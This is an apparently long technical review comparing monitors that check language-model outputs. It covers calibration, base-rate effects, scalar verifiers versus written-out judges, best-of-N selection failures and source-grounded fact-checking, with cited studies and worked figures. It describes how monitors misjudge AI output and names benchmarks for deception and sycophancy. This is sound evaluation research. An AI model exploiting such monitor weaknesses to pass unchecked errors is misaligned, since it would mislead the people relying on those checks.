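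Their algorithm assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It generates growing batches of answers and checks the highest-ranked ones until one passes. Whenever at least one sampled answer was correct, it found one, using about a third of the compute of the most efficient equally successful fixed strategy in competition maths and less than a fifth in programming. Ranking was enough because the compute-heavy check made the final decision, whereas a monitor with a veto has to make that decision from the score alone.

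### Recalibration

A developer can often convert a monitor's scores into better probabilities by collecting labelled claims and estimating how likely a claim with a given score is to be true. *Platt scaling* fits only two numbers, a and b, in the curve σ(as + b), where s is the score and σ is the logistic function. *Isotonic regression* can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. *Temperature scaling* divides the score's log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.81.

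These methods change what the scores mean, but they don't give the monitor any new information about which claims are true. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that the confidence OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated in its answers on a humour dataset had an ECE of 0.329. Platt scaling cut this to 0.031, but the Brier score only improved from 0.337 to 0.235. The reported errors are consistent with an accuracy of about 36%, and giving every answer a 36% chance of being correct would produce a Brier score of about 0.23. The rescaled confidence was therefore well calibrated but, like monitor A's scores, almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

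Temperature scaling did much worse on the same answers, with an ECE of 0.136. It can lower a confidence of 0.7 towards 0.5 but not below it, and these answers were right less than half the time.

### When few outputs are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 replies, of which 2% are false, and the monitor flags 90% of the false replies and 5% of the true ones. It catches 180 of the 200 false replies, but it also flags 490 of the 9,800 true ones. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, about 27%, are right.

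The figure depends heavily on the generator's error rate.

| Replies that are false | False replies flagged | True replies flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 498 | 8% |

Replacing the generator with a better one makes each alarm less likely to be correct, even if the monitor is just as good at telling true replies from false ones.

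The scores need rereading too. By Bayes' rule, a change in the error rate multiplies the odds that a reply is true:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds of truth / old overall odds of truth)

Developers often train monitors on equal numbers of true and false claims, so the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1. If 98% of the generator's replies are true, those odds become 49 to 1 in use. A score of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9 in training but 49 to 9 in use, which is an 84% chance of truth. A developer who wants to block replies with less than a 90% chance of being true should therefore set the threshold at about 0.16. A threshold of 0.9 would block many replies that are almost certainly true.

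The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the monitor is calibrated for a generator that is wrong 2% of the time, but customers then ask harder questions and the error rate rises to 20%. The overall odds that an answer is true fall from 49 to 1 to 4 to 1, and an answer that scores 0.9 now has a 42% chance of being true.

This correction assumes that only the proportion of false replies has changed, and that true and false replies each look the same as before. If the new errors are also subtler, the developer needs new labels.

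### Models that judge their own answers

Early evidence on generative monitors was encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was well calibrated if the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The examples mainly improved calibration rather than how well P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

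The P(IK) score in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" resembles a discriminative monitor because it comes from an added classification layer trained on labels of whether the model answered correctly. A version trained on trivia could partly tell which arithmetic and programming questions the model would get right, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated despite the added layer and relevant labels.

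Most of those models were base models. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot with further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked miscalibrated, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed this on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same effect in a much stronger model, which was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

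Nakkiran and colleagues examined calibration in more than 650 experiments on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Base models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

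One comparison suggests that the training loss causes poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to text probabilities. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example responses can also harm calibration, and that label smoothing reduces the damage. These results are compatible because cross-entropy can be expected to produce calibration only on data like the training data, and instruction examples may be very different from the test questions.

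Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. The theory predicts this miscalibration, since a model can't adjust its confidence from the start if it can't yet predict which answer it will reach. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is in the same position. The experiments tested answers, not verdicts, so they give a reason to doubt the calibration of such judges but don't show that it is poor.

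### Measurements from 2026

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √0.36, or 0.6. The last two columns of the table count wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

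| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 |

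Accuracy also fell, but even if every lost point of accuracy added a point of ECE, the drop would explain at most about two fifths of the rise in ECE.

Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference training. The DPO loss continues to fall as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so training keeps widening the gap, even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. When they ran ten rounds of DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with the same data, the ECE rose from 0.282 after the first round to 0.410 after the last. Capping the gap held the final ECE to 0.363, which is still poor.

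The chat format seems to matter as well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in that format, so nobody could separate its effect from that of training. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two in three models by giving the tuned versions the same plain prompts as the base versions. They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this for every model. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B.

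A monitor's score may also depend on whose answer it seems to be judging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A developer who asks a generator to check its own reply might therefore get better scores by pasting the reply into a new conversation.

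Recalibration can undo part of the damage. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a model had an ECE of 0.195 after DPO, 0.113 after temperature scaling and 0.024 after fine-tuning designed to restore calibration. But post-training can also make scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling can't fix. Huang and colleagues tested *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for tuned models, barely better than chance. For 68% of the confident errors, resampling produced the same false answer each time.

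### A model trained for calibrated decisions

Post-training can also aim explicitly for calibration. The company TypeSafe AI used reinforcement learning to train Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. A developer supplies a text and one or more questions, such as whether a reply contains a claim its source doesn't support, and Jev returns a probability for each question.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including hallucination, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The 7,193 examples came from five small language models, and Jev received no labelled examples from any benchmark. The main results cover the 31 benchmarks that suited a yes/no question and had enough examples both with and without the failure.

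Jev ranked examples well, with a median AUROC of 0.886 overall and 0.823 for hallucination (defined here as claims that a given source doesn't support). Its calibration looked excellent when Guo and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.047, but was worse within single benchmarks, where the median ECE was 0.168. Small samples explain only part of that error, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have had an ECE of about 0.074.

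Pooling results from different benchmarks can hide large errors that cancel out. If a monitor gives every reply a 30% chance of failure, and 10% of replies fail on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size, it is perfectly calibrated overall but 20 percentage points off on each. Jev had this problem. Although it ranked the replies well, its average probability typically missed a benchmark's actual failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

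Guo and colleagues applied the odds correction using a standard method for estimating a new failure rate from unlabelled scores, and it made the decisions worse. They measured these with F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. With a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706, and after the correction it was between 0.571 and 0.690. The correction assumes that the benchmarks differ only in their failure rates, but they also differed in other ways.

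Choosing the threshold with ten labelled examples from each benchmark worked better, raising the median F1 to 0.793. But the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On those with validated labels, this method lowered F1 by 0.025, so the threshold it selects may just fit the noise in a small sample. Jev's confidence was still informative. Its median accuracy was 79% overall and 93% on the half of the decisions where its probability was furthest from 0.5. A developer could accept Jev's decisions in those cases and send the rest to a person.

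### Classifiers that combine several scores

Another approach is to train a small classifier on the generator's own confidence scores, without changing the scores themselves. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, did this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.5 models on nine datasets of maths, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and longer texts. The classifier's inputs included token probabilities, agreement with ten further sampled answers, stated confidence and P(True). For each dataset, they trained a classifier on up to 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest, using 25 random splits.

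The best of four ways to combine the scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.06 in every setting. It also ranked answers better than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, though often only slightly. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model answered 31% of them correctly.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.54 |
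| P(True) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Agreement with sampled answers (entailment) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average of all scores | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression on all scores | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Random forest on all scores | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The weighted average and the logistic regression rank equally well, but their calibration errors differ greatly. Chauhan and colleagues chose the average's weights to maximize AUROC, which doesn't depend on the level of the scores, whereas logistic regression minimizes cross-entropy, which does. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss function, because logistic regression can also lower all its scores by a constant, which a weighted average can't do.

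P(True) had a much lower ECE, 0.07, on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. A monitor that gave every answer a score of 1 would have had the same ECE, because Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of those questions right. Good calibration on questions a generator usually gets right is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can catch the generator's errors.

These results support using a discriminative classifier as the final step in a monitor, although all of the classifier's information still comes from generative models. The classifier needs only true/false labels and, in many settings, gets most of its benefit from 100 to 200 of them.

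Chauhan and colleagues also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field. AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the transferred classifier beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings. But AUROC measures only ranking and doesn't depend on the error rate, so a transferred classifier can still rank answers well when its probabilities are wrong. One pair of datasets was HotpotQA and SimpleQA. If the two differed only in how often Gemini 2.5 Flash was right, a score that meant a 90% chance of being correct on HotpotQA would mean about 23% on SimpleQA.

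## Correct answers: scalar verifiers compared with judges that write out a check

Tim cancels a $60 cable package and signs up for Netflix at $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. A language model missed the word "each", calculated that the bundle costs $8, and concluded that Tim saves $42. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34.

Zhang and colleagues gave this solution to two verifiers. A scalar verifier scored it 0.999. A judge that wrote out its check step by step found the mistake and scored it 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, but problems like this have known answers, so researchers can count how often each kind of monitor judges solutions correctly.

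### From written checks to a score

Both verifiers started from a pretrained language model and trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The scalar verifier learned only from the labels. The judge learned to write out a check of each solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct.

For the grade-school maths problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used in training. Zhang and colleagues showed it a reference solution with the right final answer, which made errors easier to find, and threw away any check that reached the wrong verdict. This filter would have been weak without the reference solution, since a guessed verdict is right half the time.

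To score a new answer, the judge writes K separate checks c₁, c₂ and so on, and averages the probability of "Yes" after each:

score = (1/K) Σₖ p("Yes" | question, answer, cₖ)

Suppose a judge writes three checks of a wrong answer. The first two find the error and give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 that the answer is correct, but the third misses it and gives 0.98. The average is 0.35, whereas the third check alone would have passed the answer with near certainty. Averaging helps when the checks make different mistakes, but not when most of them miss the same error.

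Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports that their method, GenRM, raised the score on grade-school maths problems from 73% to 93.4%, but 73% is the generator's score with no verifier. GenRM's gain over a scalar verifier is much smaller. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on four harder maths tests for verifiers trained only on grade-school problems.

| Test | Generator alone | With scalar verifier | With written-out judge |
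|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school maths | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College maths | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The judge's lead over the scalar verifier grows from 0.5 to 3.5 points as the problems get harder. On competition problems, the judge did as well with 5 candidate solutions as the scalar verifier did with 32.

Most of the judges' advantage over scalar verifiers seems to come from the written check. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, it did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse as a prompted judge than the much smaller Gemma models trained for the job.

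But the judge trained on explanations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, while the scalar verifier trained only on labels, so some of the gain may come from what the judge learned from those explanations.

### Four kinds of verifier in 14 fields

Most early comparisons used maths. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 fields, including law, health and engineering. They compared four kinds:

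- A scalar whole-answer verifier gives one number for the complete solution.
- A scalar step-by-step verifier gives a number for each step, and the lowest becomes the solution's score.
- A written whole-answer judge writes a check and a verdict on the final answer. Its score is the average probability of "Yes" over ten checks.
- A written step-by-step judge writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error it finds, and then gives an overall verdict. Its score is also an average over ten checks.

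All four started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were trained on data from the same pool of about 84,000 solutions. Each verifier then picked one of 16 solutions to every test question. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for five generators. "Voting" is self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer. A perfect selector would succeed whenever any of the 16 solutions was correct.

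| Generator | Voting | Scalar, whole | Scalar, steps | Written, whole | Written, steps | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

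The written whole-answer judge came first with every generator, 2 to 5 points ahead of the scalar whole-answer verifier. With the strongest generator, the scalar verifiers hardly improved on voting. (The last column makes the remaining gap look larger than it is, because 16 attempts at a ten-option question will often include a lucky guess.)

The written step-by-step judge was far behind the whole-answer judge, but it narrowly beat both scalar verifiers on answers from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. Lee and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it isn't competitive.

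The order was different in maths, where people had labelled the training steps. There the scalar step-by-step verifier beat the scalar whole-answer one, and both judges that write out a check beat both scalar verifiers.

The judges that write out a check also needed less training data. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each field, so each had less data, the scalar verifiers became much worse and the judges only slightly worse. The explanations may again be part of the reason, because the judges learned from checks written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than twice the size of the verifiers.

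The judge's advantage comes with slower scoring. A scalar verifier took about 0.0005 seconds per solution, while the written whole-answer judge took about 0.057 seconds, more than 100 times as long.

### Long solutions and noisy step labels

Checking every step has poor results outside maths partly because errors compound. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step 2% of the time, independently at each step. It will pass a correct ten-step solution 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of the time, but a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time.

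Lee and colleagues put this into a theorem. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is a sum with one term for each of the T steps, and the errors in those terms add up. The expected squared error of the logarithm is at least

(σ² − 2kρ)T

where σ² is the average variance of the error per step. The other term allows for errors that partly cancel, by up to ρ for each pair of steps at most k apart. As long as σ² is larger than 2kρ, the error grows at least in proportion to the length of the solution.

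For whole-answer verifiers, the paper proves a bound that doesn't depend on T. This half of the theory is less informative because the proof assumes that the variance of such a verifier's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length. Experiments are needed to determine whether long solutions are harder to judge as a whole.

The experiments partly agree with the theory. Across the 14 fields, the written step-by-step judge gained less over voting in fields with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was positive for both whole-answer verifiers, 0.32 for the scalar one and 0.40 for the written one. It was close to zero for the scalar step-by-step verifier, which is weak support for the idea that longer solutions hurt this verifier.

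Step-by-step verifiers also have trouble with solutions that contain a mistake and then correct it. In a maths benchmark with steps labelled by people, 15.3% of cases had at least one wrong step but a right final answer. Step-by-step verifiers are trained to treat everything after an error as wrong, so they tend to reject these solutions. The larger versions did worse than the smaller ones. Whole-answer verifiers handled these solutions better. Their performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so they weren't relying only on the final answer.

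Whether this counts against step-by-step checking depends on what the monitor is for. Somebody who wants the right dose of a medicine cares about the final number, but a mathematician wouldn't accept a proof with a false step.

The labels are another problem. Having experts mark every step of a legal or medical argument is expensive, so a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, had labelled the steps for the 14 fields. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in the maths data, the scalar step-by-step verifier became much worse, while the written one was less affected.

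Noisy labels hurt the written step-by-step judge in a less direct way. The filter keeps a training check only if its verdicts match the step labels up to the first error, so checks with more steps have more chances to fail. Only 28% of solutions were kept, compared with 51% for the whole-answer judge, and long solutions were the most likely to be dropped. The judge therefore trained on shorter solutions than it was tested on. Loosening the filter raised the share kept to 45.5%, but accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's answers rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The looser filter removed only a third of the difference in length, so the experiment doesn't settle how much the filter matters.

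### Why the highest score can mislead

A verifier that scores single answers fairly well can still choose badly among many. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 60% of the time. The verifier scores every right answer 0.95 and most wrong answers 0.3, but it scores 2% of wrong answers 0.99. Each sample then has a 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8% chance of being a wrong answer that outscores every right one, and the verifier will choose a wrong answer if the samples include even one of these.

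Best-of-N selection picks a right answer 94% of the time with four samples, 77% with 32, and 36% with 128. With more samples, the generator is more likely to produce a wrong answer that the verifier overrates, and best-of-N then selects that answer because it has the highest score. Voting would keep improving with more samples, because the right answer is the most common one.

A veto is less exposed to this problem. If the monitor accepted the first answer that scored above 0.9, that answer would be wrong 1.3% of the time (0.008/0.608), however many attempts it took. But on a question that the generator gets right only once in 100 attempts, the first accepted answer would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

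Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the effect with a real scalar verifier. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten models' answers to maths problems. It scored answers from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer levelled off and then sometimes fell.

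Montgomery and colleagues then combined the scores with voting in two ways. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *Pessimistic verification* takes the average score of those solutions and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers:

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of samples and n is the number that reached this answer. Suppose 10 of 32 samples give one answer, with an average score of 0.6, and a single sample gives another, with a score of 0.95. Subtracting the penalties of 0.16 and 0.87 leaves 0.44 and 0.08, so the common answer wins. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 samples per question. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

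| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Verifier's top choice | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On AIME 2025, the verifier's top choice was almost 6 points worse than voting without a verifier. Combining the same scores with voting added 2.5 points, so the scores contained useful information that was lost by choosing only the highest-scoring answer. The combination needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. An airline's chatbot, for example, can't easily count votes among 32 differently worded replies about refunds.

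### Equal budgets

Writing out a check uses compute that could have generated more candidate answers. Montgomery and colleagues compared their scalar verifier with Heimdall, a judge that writes out its checks and is built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. They counted the compute used both to generate the solutions and to check them.

Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Scoring them with the scalar verifier added 2%. Writing one check per solution took more computation than generating the solutions, and about 76 times as much as the scalar verifier. The difference in time was even larger. On one processor, generation took 24 minutes, scalar scoring took less than 2 seconds, and writing two checks per solution took 57 minutes.

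Some of that difference comes from the judge's size rather than from writing, because the judge is about 21 times as large as the scalar verifier. The experiment compares a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses much more, and doesn't show how a large scalar verifier would have done.

With equal compute, scalar scores combined with voting did better up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 22.5 minutes, per problem. Above that, the written judge did better if it wrote two checks per solution. With only one check per solution, it did worse even with 128 solutions. At the budget where the two methods performed equally well, the paper's compute figures allow about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or about nine with two written checks each.

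The paper's most prominent figure, a 15.3-point lead for the scalar method on AIME 2025, comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes. That is enough time for about 16 solutions with scalar scores but only one with two written checks, which leaves the judge nothing to choose from. The scalar method's lead falls to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, which allows the judge four solutions.

A monitor that checks one reply before a customer sees it has no pool of candidates to enlarge, so the operator only has to decide whether a better verdict is worth the wait and the cost.

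### Stronger models in 2026

Comparisons from 2026 use stronger generators but rarely match the verifiers so closely. *RRC* (2026) is an exception, though it uses a small model. It compares a scalar and a generative reward model trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The generative one was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of that advantage disappeared when its scores were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that the generative model had learned to compare answers, whereas a reward has to be meaningful on its own. A veto threshold also requires scores that are meaningful on their own.

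The largest gap appears in research-level maths. For *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected problems from mathematicians, and experts marked solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models as right or wrong. Two scalar reward models, each with 72 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.21. Guessing would give 0.5, so they usually scored wrong solutions above right ones. Four prompted judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.71.

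The comparison is unfair to the scalar models, which are older than the judges and scored each solution once, while the judges assessed each one 64 times. Still, it shows that a scalar verifier trained on easier maths can do worse than chance on the work of much stronger models. One of the two generative reward models also scored no better than chance, so writing out an assessment doesn't guarantee that a verifier will be useful.

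Son and colleagues gave a model each candidate solution as a worked example and measured how well the model then solved related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this method raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80.

Scalar scores still work well as weights for votes. On competition problems from 2024 to 2026, *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports that picking the top-scoring answer was often a poor choice and that weighted voting was noticeably more robust. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), a verifier that needs little compute, used in this way, beat plain voting by up to 7.9 points with 128 samples and outperformed larger off-the-shelf verifiers. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that a tiny two-layer network that reads the generator's internal activations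 beat a 7-billion-parameter scalar verifier by up to 4.2 points.

Prompting a strong model to score its own answers did not improve on voting. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and then rate them. On olympiad problems, its top-rated answers were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for voting. Voting across several independently trained models reached 72.6%. Each of those models solved the problems itself and did not check other answers, so the result is evidence for asking other models but little evidence about judging.

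A judge that writes out its check may also be solving the problem instead of checking the answer. GenRM does this explicitly when it writes an "expected answer" for a step and compares the solution with it. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studies questions about videos, warns that a verifier can beat voting just because it answers the questions better than the generator. The person who gets the answer is no worse off, but such a result doesn't support premise 1, that checking is easier than producing.

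### Judges that run tests

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads an agent's work on a computer task and rates it on a 20-point scale. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 60% on a rating of 15 and 40% on 16, the score is 15.4, while an ordinary judge would report 15, the most likely rating. Ordinary ratings produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Averaging over all 20 ratings instead of using only the most likely one raised accuracy at picking the better of two attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%.

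*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge tools. The judge lists what the task requires before seeing the agent's own account, then inspects the files and runs programs to check each requirement. The paper compared this with Kwok and colleagues' method, which only reads the record, on 36 command-line tasks. Each task had five attempts, some successful and some failed. With the same underlying model, the judge that ran checks picked a successful attempt in 30 tasks, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' method.

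However, the scoring favours the judge with tools. This judge gives each attempt one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted", so several attempts can easily tie for first, and a task counts as a success if any of them was correct. With another underlying model, the method that only reads the record reached about 28.

The scores based on reading would also be a poor basis for rejecting attempts. Of 180 attempts, 139 scored between 0.45 and 0.55, although the pools contained both successes and failures. The judge with tools can report that it could not verify something, and it gives the evidence for its verdict.

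### How to combine repeated checks

Averaging checks makes sense when each is right more often than not. If 60% of checks pass a particular wrong answer, a single check catches the error 40% of the time, but a majority vote over many checks will almost never catch it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that with real judges, too, taking a majority of repeated verdicts could make the accepted answers less reliable.

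Proofs are especially prone to this because an error may be in just one line of many. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting over repeated checks hardly helped, and that giving more weight to checks that found an error worked better. In the simplest version, one objection is enough to reject a proof. If each check has a 30% chance of finding an error, a majority of nine checks will find it 10% of the time, but at least one of the nine will find it 96% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 2% of valid proofs, using nine checks will reject 17% of them.

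A monitor that can veto answers has to limit how often it rejects correct ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports the share of invalid proofs that a monitor rejects while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. The underlying model was gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was too weak to solve many of the problems reliably. The datasets Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval contain proofs for competition and research problems, and Hard2Verify contains open-ended maths.

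| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written check | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 checks | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros for a single check probably result from the 5% limit on rejecting valid proofs, not from a failure to find errors. A yes/no verdict has no threshold to adjust, so if the check rejects too many valid proofs, the only way to stay within the limit is to pass everything. With sixteen checks, a developer can set a threshold on the number of objections.

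OSVerify splits verification between a proposer, which looks for possible errors, and a validator, which decides whether they are real. Training the validator on labelled errors raised the rejection rate on Putnam100 from 70.4% to 89.6%, and the trained version matched the untrained one with about a quarter of the computing power. Training brought no improvement on Hard2Verify. The training rewards correct verdicts, as discriminative training does, but the validator judges one objection at a time, which another model has already written down.

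## Supported claims: small classifiers and language-model judges checking text against a source

Most of what a chatbot writes has no reference answer to compare it with, but it often has a source, such as a company's rules, a news article or a page of search results. A monitor can then check whether the source supports each claim. Unsupported claims are common. The company Vectara tests how faithfully language models summarize documents, and in its October 2026 results the latest models from four leading developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

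### One sentence, two checkers

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, split an answer into sentences and pair each one with one or more documents. A function M(D,c) returns 1 if document D supports sentence c, and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence passes if at least one of its documents supports it:

supported(c) = maxⱼ M(Dⱼ,c)

One of their examples is an interview about airlines. The first speaker says airlines will blame the weather and labour problems as things they can't control. The second objects, but then accepts the weather as an excuse and rejects only labour problems. A language model summarized this by writing that some airlines call both things uncontrollable "but experts disagree".

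That sentence contains four facts: what airlines say about the weather, what they say about labour, and that experts disagree on each. The interview doesn't support the claim that experts disagree about the weather, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

A small classifier reads the interview and the sentence together and returns a score, perhaps 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence is classified as unsupported, but the score doesn't show which fact failed. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning might list the four facts, find the relevant lines for each, note that the second speaker accepted the weather as an excuse, and then give the same verdict. This lets a person go straight to the error, but it requires the judge to generate a paragraph instead of a single score.

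The number of checks makes this expensive. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography. Splitting sentences into facts took two to four times as many calls and didn't clearly improve scores. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points, while the best small model's fell by 1.4.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

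The small model's score comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from ten existing datasets and later extended to eleven. In each dataset, people marked whether a document supports a claim. Language models wrote most of the claims, and the documents include news articles, meeting transcripts and web pages. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers without tuning for individual datasets.

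The test set has 29,320 claims, of which 22,832 are supported. A checker that approved everything would therefore be right 78% of the time, so the benchmark uses balanced accuracy instead:

½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

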